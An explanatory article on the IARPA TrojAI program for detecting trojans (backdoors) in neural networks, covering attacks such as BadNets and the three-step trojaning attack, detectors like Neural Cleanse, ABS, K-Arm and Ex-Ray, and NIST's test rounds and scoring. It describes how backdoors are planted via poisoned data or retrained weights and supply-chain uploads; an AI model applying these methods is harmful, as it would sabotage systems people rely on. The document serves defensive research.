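# The IARPA TrojAI program for detecting trojans in neural networks

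## Trojans in neural networks and the founding of TrojAI, to 2019

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a US government research program on hidden sabotage in AI systems. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented it to researchers in 2019 and ran it from 2020. The agency paid teams to write software that estimates the probability that a finished neural network contains a trojan. A trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is a behavior hidden in the network's weights that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, an odd phrase in a sentence or a color filter over a photograph. The program's own testers trained 19,264 networks, roughly half of them with trojans, to try the detectors on, according to the program's final report,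 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

### How altered examples plant a trojan

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, often millions of them. To build one that sorts photographs of road signs, an engineer collects photographs, labels each one ("stop", "speed limit") and runs them through the network. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. A loss function measures how far the answers are from the labels, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss. Nobody writes a rule that stop signs are red octagons. Because the network learns to reproduce the labels, a person who can slip in a few false ones can influence what it learns.

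Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into an attack in *BadNets*. They began with 8,612 photographs containing US traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of some stop signs, relabeled those copies "speed limit", and trained a standard network on the original and altered photographs together. To fit both sets of labels, the network had to learn to detect the yellow square and let it override the other features of the sign. The researchers repeated the experiment using a picture of a bomb as the trigger, then a picture of a flower.

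| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger labeled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to output, here "speed limit". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the trojan behavior, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A trojaned model is a network that contains a trojan, and a clean model is one trained without a trojan. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy that doesn't arouse suspicion.

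The trick also worked outdoors. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their network labeled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards, and made sure no cars were around.)

Ordinary testing misses these trojans because a buyer checks the network on photographs held back from training. None of those photographs shows a yellow square on a stop sign, so the trojan never fires. In the situation that Gu and colleagues describe, the buyer accepts any network that reaches an agreed accuracy, so a trojaned network can pass. The bomb trigger did lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 12 points, while average accuracy fell by three. But a buyer who has paid someone else to do the training usually has no trojan-free version of the network to compare it with. For this reason, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley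 (2020) measure accuracy on clean data, success on triggered data, and accuracy on clean examples of the classes the attacker tampered with. Their paper, *The TrojAI Software Framework*, describes the tools that the program's testers at Johns Hopkins built for making trojaned models.

In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with 10% of the training images poisoned. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed far fewer in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000, fewer than one in ten thousand, and got an ASR above 90%. Their attacker knew neither the design of the network nor the rest of the training data. They also used a trigger that a person can wear, a particular pair of reading glasses, which made the system identify the wearer as the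 target person.

### Trojans and adversarial examples

A trojan attack happens while a model is being made or before it reaches its user. It is easy to confuse with the better-known adversarial example, an input altered to fool a trained model that nobody has tampered with. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) quotes Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, who described a classifier mistaking a tank for a school bus and called this "sort of an optical illusion for a machine-learning system".

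Wang, Yao and colleagues also note in *Neural Cleanse* that, in practice, a trigger works on almost any image that carries it, whereas the alteration in an adversarial example works only on the image it was made for.

That second difference is less reliable than it looks. By 2019 researchers had published adversarial patches that fooled a model on many images at once, and others that still worked when the viewing angle changed. The program's call for proposals, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), conceded that such patches can cause exactly the errors that trojans cause. The only difference left is that somebody put the trojan there. A detector that receives a finished model has no access to that history, so if it finds a patch that reliably causes an error, it may have found either a trojan or an adversarial patch.

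The drafters tried to reduce the number of natural flaws that could be mistaken for trojans. The testers would train their models with the best published defenses against adversarial examples. Triggers would have a minimum size and would have to work under different lighting and from different angles. In the opening stage, each trigger would make the model give the same wrong answer for inputs of every class, which a natural flaw seldom does. The drafters also hoped that trojans would have a recognizable pattern, since early work suggested that a planted error needs a smaller, more exact change to the input than a natural one. Even so, false positives remained a major issue throughout the program, according to Reese and colleagues.

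### Attacks and defenses before the program

Poisoning requires access to the training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, did without it. Their attacker downloads a finished model and works backward in three steps:

1. The attacker picks a region of the image for the trigger (a small logo, say) and a neuron inside the network that responds to that region, then searches for the pixel values that excite the neuron most. Those pixels become the trigger.
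2. For each answer the network can give, the attacker starts from a bland average image and adjusts it until the network gives that answer with high confidence. The results look nothing like the original training pictures, but they can stand in for them.
3. The attacker retrains only the later layers of the network on these substitutes, with correct labels on the plain copies and the target label on the copies that carry the trigger.

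The retraining ties the excited neuron to the target answer, while the copies without the trigger preserve the network's other behavior. Liu and colleagues attacked five networks, used for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, classifying the attitude of a sentence, and driving. The face network identified anyone whose photograph bore a small translucent stamp as the actor A.J. Buckley. The attack took minutes to hours, the trigger worked almost every time, and errors on the original test data rose by 2.35 percentage points on average. Protecting the training data, even perfectly, does not prevent this attack, because someone can alter the model file on its way to the user.

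Defenders had made less progress. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned examples leave a statistical trace in a network's internal representation of its training data. They deleted the examples that showed the trace and retrained the network, which brought errors on triggered inputs to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Bryant Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used a related idea. A genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square get the same label for different reasons, so they activate different neurons in the last hidden layer, and a clustering algorithm can separate the two groups.

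Both methods appear to work well under their own assumptions, but they need the training data. A tool called SentiNet instead needed an input that already contained the trigger. Neural Cleanse came closest to what IARPA wanted because it works from the model and a set of clean examples. It searches for the smallest patch of pixels that would make the model assign every input to one class. The Army Research Office's drafters called it relevant but too narrow because it looked for a pattern at fixed pixels, while a sticker on a real sign can appear in different places, at an angle and in poor light. It also struggled with simpler images. When Karra and colleagues ran it on their own trojaned digit classifiers, it flagged about 18% of them.

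### The supply-chain worry

IARPA was concerned about models that organizations get from outside sources. Training a network is expensive, so organizations pay a vendor to do it, or download a public model and adapt it to their own task, a practice called transfer learning. Adapting a model does not reliably remove a trojan. Gu and colleagues took another of their trojaned US sign networks, one trained to give a random wrong label whenever the trigger appeared, and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network without a trojan, but only 61.6% when the signs carried the old trigger. When they strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger before the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Even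 then, the trojan was weaker than in the original US network, where the trigger had cut accuracy to 1.3%.

IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian, and then hand out the patches. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which became one of the program's testers, had already demonstrated something similar. APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI* reports that the researcher trained a copy of a popular vision network, in a matter of hours, to classify people wearing a particular trigger as teddy bears. It also quotes Karra as saying, "The AI supply chain will probably always have holes."

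The worry was about attacks that had not yet been seen in practice, and it largely still is. Reese and colleagues reported in 2026 that hidden triggers were not currently appearing in real-world use, and that trials of the program's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The program set out to learn whether the detectors are reliable, and because this is still not known, the findings are only mildly reassuring.

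### Dates and participants

IARPA posted a draft of the call for proposals in December 2018 and asked industry for comments by 4 January, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*. On 26 February 2019 it held a proposers' day, where interested teams could hear the plan and ask questions. The Army Research Office and IARPA jointly issued the final call on 2 May, with full proposals due on 25 July. Work began in 2020. The plan was for two years of work by eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. In 2022 IARPA extended the program into a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and added the task of removing trojans.

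Four organizations held the main contracts as performers, the program's word for the teams that built detectors:

- ARM, the chip designer, with the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County
- the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), on its own
- Peraton, a government contractor, with Purdue University, the University of Massachusetts and Indiana University
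- SRI International, a research institute, with Boston University and Stony Brook University

Some researchers who had developed trojan attacks later worked on detecting them. The program's final report lists Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, among the performers.

A separate test team built the models and scored the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, led the team together with APL, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories.

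### What the program took on and what it left out

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about who attacks and what the defender has to work with, was that a customer had bought a model built by a third party. The customer had the complete model, with its code, architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and weights, and might also have a few clean example inputs, but had no training data, record of the training, or example of the trigger. A detector had to use only what the customer had to return the probability that the model contained a trojan, with no human involved.

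Searching the training data for poison was therefore out of scope, which excluded the most successful defenses of 2018. The U.S. Army Research Office's drafters gave two reasons. Modern datasets contain about a billion items, too many to clean or monitor, and the user of a model is often not the one who trained it. The second reason is stronger, because a buyer cannot inspect data that the seller does not hand over. But it does not apply to a company that trains its own models on text and pictures from the internet. Such a company can take in poison too, and it has the data to search. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that risk and mention some limited work on poisoned data.

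The drafters also ruled out several shortcuts. Performers could not compare a model with a copy known to be clean, since a customer with such a copy would have little need for a detector. They could not try every possible trigger, and the testers meant to make the range of triggers too large for that anyway. A method also could not depend on knowing how the attacker had planted the trojan. The drafters did not expect how the trojan was planted to affect detection much, but they reserved the right to vary it in later stages if it did.

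The test team also left out altered architectures. An attacker can hide a trojan in a network's structure instead of its weights, for example by replacing a standard operation between layers with a malicious one. Reese and colleagues argue that a customer can catch this by reading the network's definition, because most models follow well-known published designs and a seller would have to explain any departure. This argument is fair for the standard image and language networks used in the program's tests, but weaker for an unusual design that has no published version to check against.

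## How the test rounds worked

The test team evaluated detectors in rounds. For each round, it built a new dataset of trained models, some clean and some trojaned, and opened a public leaderboard where performers could submit a detector and see its score. Researchers outside the program could also register and compete. The team tried to make each round harder than the last, and designed the datasets to learn what makes a trojan hard to find.

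### From upload to leaderboard

A team first registered and named a contact at its institution. NIST was going to run outsiders' code on government computers, and it wanted somebody to call if the code did anything unusual. The steps after that come from NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for participants, and from Reese and colleagues:

1. The team packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds the program and all the software libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on NIST's machines as on the team's own.
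2. The team uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account. NIST policy forbids incoming connections to the test machine, so a script on that machine checks the account for new files about every ten minutes.
3. The script puts the container in a queue. When its turn comes, the script copies it to a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the hardware, which has its own graphics processor and no internet connection.
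4. The virtual machine starts the container once for each test model. The detector gets the model file and usually some clean example inputs, and it writes down one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model contains a trojan. If it runs out of time, NIST enters 0.5 for each missing answer.
5. NIST compares the answers with the truth and posts the score on the leaderboard.

The time limits were fairly tight. Round 2 (image-classification-aug2020) had 144 test models and a limit of 24 hours, or ten minutes per model. Round 3 (image-classification-dec2020) had 288 models, and Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced a new limit of 36 hours in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, or seven and a half minutes per model. The limits mattered most for trigger inversion, one of the program's two main approaches to detection, which takes a lot of computing to search for an input change that would make the model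 misbehave as a trojaned one does.

Teams could debug on a second queue, the "smoke test" server. As NIST's *System Architecture* explains, it ran a container on a small public dataset for at most 30 minutes. The team could then read the full log. On the real test, NIST suppressed everything the container printed, because it could otherwise have copied details of the hidden models into its log.

From round 9 (nlp-summary-jan2022) onward, each container also needed a second mode for retraining its detector on a new set of example models. NIST hoped this would let future users adapt a detector by supplying examples, without adjusting settings by hand, but it did not expect the detectors of the time to do this reliably.

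NIST kept the test models and ran the performers' detectors itself. Sending out the models and asking for the answers back would have been easier for everyone, because research code tends to need its author nearby and debugging through Google Drive was slow. But performers who had the models could have assisted their detectors, or even solved the hard cases themselves. Reese and colleagues add that someone who can feed inputs to a model and read its outputs may simply notice the trojan behavior. That can be a good way to find a trojan, but IARPA was funding software that works without a person.

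### Training, test and holdout sets

The test team split each detection dataset into a public training set, with labels showing whether each model had a trojan, and a hidden test set for the leaderboard. For most rounds it also kept a second hidden set, the holdout set. In round 1 (image-classification-jun2020), the training set had 1,000 models and the test and holdout sets had 100 each.

The second hidden set was needed because a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, depending on server load, and each score revealed a little about the test models. Suppose a team submits ten equally good versions of a detector. One will score best on those 100 models by luck. If the team keeps that version, makes ten variations on it and again keeps the best, it selects for luck a second time. Eventually the detector suits the 100 test models better than it suits models in general, and its score overstates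 how well it works. This is overfitting, and it can happen without anyone cheating or seeing a test model.

Performers could not tune their detectors against the holdout set in this way, because the testers ran only selected containers on it. When round 1 ended in August 2020, they selected the containers that had reached the pass mark on the test set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five such containers from four teams. Three reached the pass mark again on the holdout set, and NIST concluded that the participants had not collectively overfit the test set. The other two missed it by less than the margin of error, so they are weak evidence against that conclusion. But with only 100 models, mild overfitting could have gone unnoticed.

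NIST published the hidden sets of the early rounds after those rounds closed. It later kept all rounds open to new submissions, and when the testers wanted to check a detector, they ran it on the holdout set.

### Cross-entropy and clipped probabilities

The leaderboard first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as a detector becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The penalty for a single model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is the average penalty over all the test models, so lower is better.

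If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a trojan, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.1, and the penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. At 0.99 the penalty is 4.61, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693 whether or not the model has a trojan. NIST set the pass mark for round 1 at half of that, 0.3465. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.71 would score about this well.

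Performers soon found that they could improve their scores by clipping, which means replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones. For example, a detector that classifies 90 of 100 models correctly and always answers either 0.01 or 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.61 for each of its ten errors. Its average penalty over all 100 models is 0.47, which fails. If the team changes every 0.99 to 0.9 and every 0.01 to 0.1, the detector makes the same ten errors, but its average penalty falls to 0.33, which passes.

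A few confident errors can considerably raise a detector's average penalty. In round 1, a software bug caused two of the 100 test models to be labeled "trojaned" although they contained no trigger, according to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the documentation for that round. A detector that correctly gave both models a 0.01 probability of being trojaned would have received a penalty of 4.61 for each, which adds 0.09 to the average, more than a quarter of the pass mark.

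Cross-entropy is useful because it reflects how well a detector's probabilities are calibrated. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the models rated at 0.9 are trojaned, and a customer can weigh the risk accordingly. The early detectors often put models on the correct side of 0.5 but were poorly calibrated, and Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time on calibration. The program eventually made AUC its primary measure so that teams would concentrate on telling trojaned models from clean ones.

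### AUC

AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one:

| Trojaned model | Clean model | Trojaned model scored higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
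| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the cutoff for calling a model trojaned moves from 0 to 1. The area under it equals the share of pairs in the right order.

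AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector in the example divided all its answers by ten, its AUC would still be 0.75, even though it would now give its most suspicious model a 9% chance of containing a trojan. Scoring by AUC removes the reward for clipping, but it also drops part of what IARPA had asked for, a probability that a customer could act on. A customer with one model to check has to pick a cutoff, and a high AUC does not help them choose one.

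AUC is also coarse when there are few test models. The test set of round 19 (llm-pretrain-apr2024) had six trojaned and six clean language models, which makes 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. A detector that ranked one trojaned model below all the clean ones but made no other mistakes would get six pairs wrong and score 0.83 instead of 1.0.

Neither measure shows how well a detector would work on other kinds of models. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested.

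### The models and the shrinking training sets

The program's 19,264 models fall into 27 datasets and take up 3.26 terabytes. The table groups the counts that Reese and colleagues give for each dataset:

| Domain | Datasets | Models | Size (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (before large language models) | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Malware and network security | 6 | 2,568 | 44 |
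| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | 3,259 |

The large language models make up 1% of the collection by number and a quarter of it by size. The team also had 28,235 models left over, some because they missed the accuracy required for release and others because they exceeded the number needed for a round.

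In the first five rounds, the training sets had at least 1,000 models each. The largest, with 1,656, was in round 5 (nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021). One month later, round 6 (nlp-sentiment-classification-apr2021) had 48 training models and 480 test models. Most later rounds had between 50 and 300 training models, and the two rounds on detecting trojans in large language models had 12 and 11.

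Reese and colleagues write that the program did this to push performers toward more general methods and to make the test more realistic. A customer who has bought one model is unlikely to own a thousand similar ones labeled as trojaned or clean. The cost of training large language models was probably another reason.

Performers sometimes began with fewer models than these counts suggest. Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, told participants in a reinforcement learning round that they would get one example model at first, and more once scores stopped improving. The final report lists 222 training models for that round. It lists 12 for round 19, while NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes a training set of two, both trojaned, and refers performers to a public repository for clean examples. Models released later may account for the difference.

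Small training sets hurt weight analysis the most. This is the program's other main approach, which looks for a trojan in statistics of the model's weights without running the model on inputs. Many of these detectors learn to tell clean weights from trojaned ones using labeled examples, and they can't learn much from a dozen. The shrinking sets also make scores from 2020 hard to compare with scores from 2024, because the amount of training data changed along with the task and the models.

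### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

The test team could use poisoned data to train a trojaned model from scratch or to fine-tune an existing one. Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on new examples. The choice affects how easy the trojan is to find.

Two clean networks that start from different random weights and learn the same road signs end up with very different weights, even if they give the same answers, because many arrangements of weights can represent the same skill. A weight analysis detector then has to find the small changes due to a trojan among large, irrelevant differences. Fine-tuned models are much easier to compare. If they all start from one public model, their weights stay close to that model's, so a detector can subtract the original weights and look for a trojan in the small remainder.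 Trigger inversion depends less on comparing weights because it tests how the model responds to inputs, and Reese and colleagues report that it did better on models trained from scratch.

For this reason the team trained models from scratch whenever it could. It lacked the resources to do this for the large language models, so it fine-tuned all of them. The object detection rounds were among the first to use public models as a starting point. The call for proposals had ruled out comparing a model with a copy known to be clean, but fine-tuning made a similar comparison possible. In round 19 the team made half the models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Those models came with the original weights in a separate file.

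Reese and colleagues call training from scratch both more challenging and more realistic. It is clearly more challenging for weight analysis, but the claim that it is more realistic is more doubtful, at least for language models. They describe an attacker who downloads a model from the public repository Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender who suspects this can download the original too.

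### How the testers estimated what makes detection hard

Detectors might do badly in a round because, for example, the triggers were too small or the networks too varied, and the cause can't be identified from the average score alone. The testers used design of experiments to separate such causes. This branch of statistics deals with choosing what to vary, and in which combinations, before collecting data.

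NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes the plan for round 2, which had three main factors with 12 possible combinations. The trigger was either a colored polygon on the sign or a photo filter over the whole image. The model sorted signs into around 10 or around 20 classes. The trojan affected one class, two classes or all of them.

The testers spread both kinds of trigger, polygons and filters, over the other factors, so they can compare the average cross-entropy on polygon models and on filter models, and the other factors should roughly balance out. If they had used filters only in models with around 20 classes and detectors had done poorly on those models, nobody could have told whether the filter or the number of classes was responsible. The testers also let many other properties vary at random and recorded them, including the color of the trigger, the amount of rain and fog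 in the images, and the network's architecture, chosen from more than 20 designs.

For round 1, NIST plotted each model's cross-entropy against trigger size, the share of poisoned images and the architecture. These plots are easy to read, but they can miss combined effects, such as a small trigger that is hard to find only in one architecture. The testers later tried several other methods. One was based on eigenvectors, but they could not reproduce its findings with the method they tried next. Reese and colleagues describe the procedure the testers settled on.

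The analysts first select detectors to study, by default those with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and answers for more than half of the models. They use only models that performers had not seen, and they drop properties that largely duplicate one another. They then fit a decision tree to each detector as a simple, readable approximation of it. The tree predicts whether the detector will judge a model correctly, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the model's properties, such as "Is the trigger a filter?" or "Does the model have more than 15 classes?"

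Next the analysts compute Shapley values, which divide each of the tree's predictions into contributions from the individual properties. The average size of a property's contribution is an estimate of how much that property changes the detector's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the property raises or lowers it. To find the direction, they vary one property at a time, see how the tree's predictions change, and check the direction against the detector's actual results.

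The percentages are rough estimates. In round 4 (image-classification-feb2021), the properties that the testers could control allowed about 900 million different models, and the analysis covered around 300. Filling the gaps is slow, because even a simple image model takes five to ten hours to train on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. The analysts also set no limit on the depth of the trees and checked them against the same dataset they had used to build them. A deep tree can memorize a few hundred cases, so a close match is not strong evidence that the tree captures how the detector behaves.

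The original design also helps separate cause from correlation only for the factors that the testers set themselves. They could give a model a filter trigger, but they could not set its exact accuracy after training or the number of passes through the data it would need. If detectors do worse on less accurate models, the low accuracy may be the cause, or something else may have made those models both less accurate and harder to judge.

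## Image classification rounds, 2020 to early 2021

The first four rounds tested detectors on image classifiers. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers studying adversarial examples had long worked with such networks, and that the networks' mathematics helps a detector because a small change in a pixel's color causes a small, calculable change in the output. A detector can therefore start from an ordinary photograph and alter it step by step until the network gives a chosen answer.

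NIST first held a rehearsal, called round 0. It describes the round as a test of the equipment and asks researchers to use the later datasets instead (*Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset*, 2020).

### From colored polygons to conditional triggers

The testers invented about 600 traffic signs and pasted them onto photographs of real roads. They varied the viewing angle, the zoom, the sign's position and the weather, so that a model had to learn the sign itself. In rounds 1 to 3, the models classified more than 99% of clean images correctly.

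In Round 1, the simplest, each model sorted signs into five classes and had one of three common architectures. The trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides in a single random color, placed somewhere on the sign. It covered about 6% or 20% of the sign, and the testers poisoned about 10% or 50% of the images in the target class. NIST found no clear relationship between the detectors' cross-entropy and the architecture, the size of the trigger or the share of poisoned images.

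Round 2 models had more classes, up to 25, and many more possible architectures than Round 1 models. Detectors received only 10 or 20 clean example images per class, down from 100. NIST also introduced five "Instagram" filters, such as Gotham, Nashville and Toaster, as triggers. Because these filters recolor the whole image, a detector that searches for a compact patch cannot find them.

Some trojans in round 2 affected only one or two classes. Their triggers are called class-conditional, while a trigger that works on images of every class is called global. A class-conditional trigger might make a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but have no effect on a warning sign. To teach a model this distinction, the testers often also pasted the trigger onto other signs and left their labels correct. The model then had to learn the combination of sign and trigger, because the trigger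 alone did not predict the label.

Round 3 opened on 29 October 2020. Kulp-McDowall told participants that the program was moving on because of the progress so far and concerns about false positives in round 2. The new models had the same design as before, but the testers added adversarial training, which involves altering some training images to fool the model and training it to label them correctly anyway. This leaves the model with fewer natural weaknesses that a detector could mistake for a trojan. According to NIST's documentation for the round, *image-classification-dec2020*, the testers used two versions of the technique, allowed each color value to shift by at most 4, 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 255, and altered the images in 10% or 30% of the training batches.

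Round 4 followed soon afterwards, with training data dated 14 December in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020). A model could now contain two triggers, which could affect different classes or the same class in different ways. For instance, a model could classify a class 2 sign as class 3 if the sign had a red polygon on it, and as class 4 if the polygon was blue.

In round 4, apparently for the first time, the testers also made triggers that depended on location or color. A spatial-conditional trigger works only in one part of the image, such as the lower left of the sign. A spectral-conditional trigger works only in one color, so a red polygon causes the error but a green polygon of the same shape does not. *Round5 is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2021) announced on 24 February that the next round would use text models.

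### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Trigger inversion takes a trained model and tries to reconstruct a trigger that an attacker could have planted in it. The clearest example is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 and several performers set out to improve.

It describes a possible trigger with two sets of numbers. The mask, *m*, has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the original pixel to cover. The pattern, *p*, contains the colors to cover it with. Applying them to a clean image *x* gives an altered image *x′*:

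*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces it completely. For each class *t*, Neural Cleanse searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

*L*(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + λ · |*m*|

on average over the clean example images. Here *f*(*x′*) is the network's output for the altered image, and *L* is a loss that is small when the network assigns the image to class *t*. The quantity |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The number λ sets the penalty for covering them. If λ is too low, the search returns a trigger that covers most of the picture, and if it is too high, the trigger stops working. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search to keep the trigger working on about 99% of the images.

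The search always finds a patch, even in a clean model, because painting over enough of a stop sign can turn it into a speed-limit sign. In a clean model, the patch usually has to be large, because it must override the evidence in the rest of the picture for every kind of sign. In a trojaned model, a small patch is enough, because the attacker has trained the model to give the target answer whenever that patch is present. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

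Neural Cleanse decides whether a mask is "much smaller" than the others by comparing its size with the median. Suppose a model has five classes, and the search returns masks that cover 60, 72, 65, 8 and 70 pixels. The median is 65. The distances from it are 5, 7, 0, 57 and 5, and their median is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets a typical spread of 7.4. It flags any class whose mask is more than twice this spread below the median. The 8-pixel mask is 57 pixels below the median, or 7.7 times the spread, so Neural Cleanse reports a trojan.

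The method assumes that one trigger works on images of every class, that most classes are free of trojans, and that the trigger is a patch in a fixed position. These assumptions did not hold in the later rounds.

### The cost of searching every pair of classes

A detector looking for global triggers in a model with *N* classes runs *N* searches, one for each possible target class. These searches miss class-conditional triggers, because no small patch makes the model classify images of *every* class as the target. To find a class-conditional trigger, the detector has to pair each source class with every other class as the target, which takes *N*(*N* − 1) searches.

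| Classes | Searches for global triggers | Searches for class-conditional triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 25 | 600 |

Round 3 allowed seven and a half minutes per model. For a model with 25 classes, that was 18 seconds for each target class but only three-quarters of a second for each pair of source and target classes. Performers therefore had to skip most of the searches or stop them early.

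Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) starts from neurons instead of classes. Xiangyu Zhang's group at Purdue published it in 2019, before the program's work began. ABS runs a clean image through the network and raises the activation of one neuron in an inner layer while holding the others in that layer fixed. A single neuron seldom decides a clean model's answer, so if raising one pushes images of different classes toward the same answer, ABS flags it. The method then runs a computationally intensive search, only for flagged neurons, to find a patch that activates them. ABS suits trojans that depend on one neuron or a few, but Reese and colleagues note that methods of this kind can take a lot of computing on large models with many neurons.

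K-Arm, also from the Purdue team, keeps the search over classes but divides the time differently. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of *K* slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. K-Arm briefly optimizes the trigger for one class, then chooses which class to work on next. It favors classes whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly, since a planted trigger tends to be easier to find than an accidental one. The choice is partly random, so a class whose trigger shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen later.

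How fast a trigger shrinks matters because its size alone can be misleading early in the search. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's target label had the smallest trigger after the first pass. In another, the target label's trigger was larger than those of many other labels until the fifth pass, so a detector that dropped the largest triggers at the start would have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, and was slightly more accurate.

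### Separating planted triggers from ordinary ones

With class-conditional triggers, a small trigger is also weaker evidence of a trojan. If two signs differ only in a small symbol, a patch that adds the symbol will make even a clean model classify one as the other. Such weaknesses, called natural trojans, act like trojans but arise in ordinary training. They caused many false positives, especially in round 2, whose models had no adversarial training.

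The Purdue team designed Ex-Ray to filter them out. It takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks whether the trigger merely imitates the ordinary difference between two classes:

1. Ex-Ray records the activations in an inner layer for clean images of the source class and clean images of the target class.
2. It searches for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the activations swaps the answers in both directions. These neurons represent the features that distinguish the two classes.
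3. It repeats the search with clean source images and the same images carrying the suspected trigger.
4. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, Ex-Ray dismisses the trigger as natural. If they don't, the trigger stays under suspicion.

The performers describe two men who differ only in their noses. Putting one man's nose on the other's photograph changes who the model recognizes, but the nose is not a trojan. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41%, of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and of a scanner from SRI by 2 to 15%. It is weak against an attacker who picks a trigger that resembles a real feature of the target class, since it would then be likely to classify the planted trigger as natural.

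Many combinations of mask and pattern can fool a network, and an unguided search often returns specks scattered across the image, which look nothing like a sticker. SRI's TopoTrigger adds two terms to the quantity that the search minimizes. One uses persistent homology, a mathematical tool for measuring the shape of data, to penalize masks made of many disconnected pieces. The other penalizes candidates that resemble those already found, so repeated searches produce a variety of shapes and colors. One of them is then more likely to match the real trigger when nobody knows which class the attacker chose.

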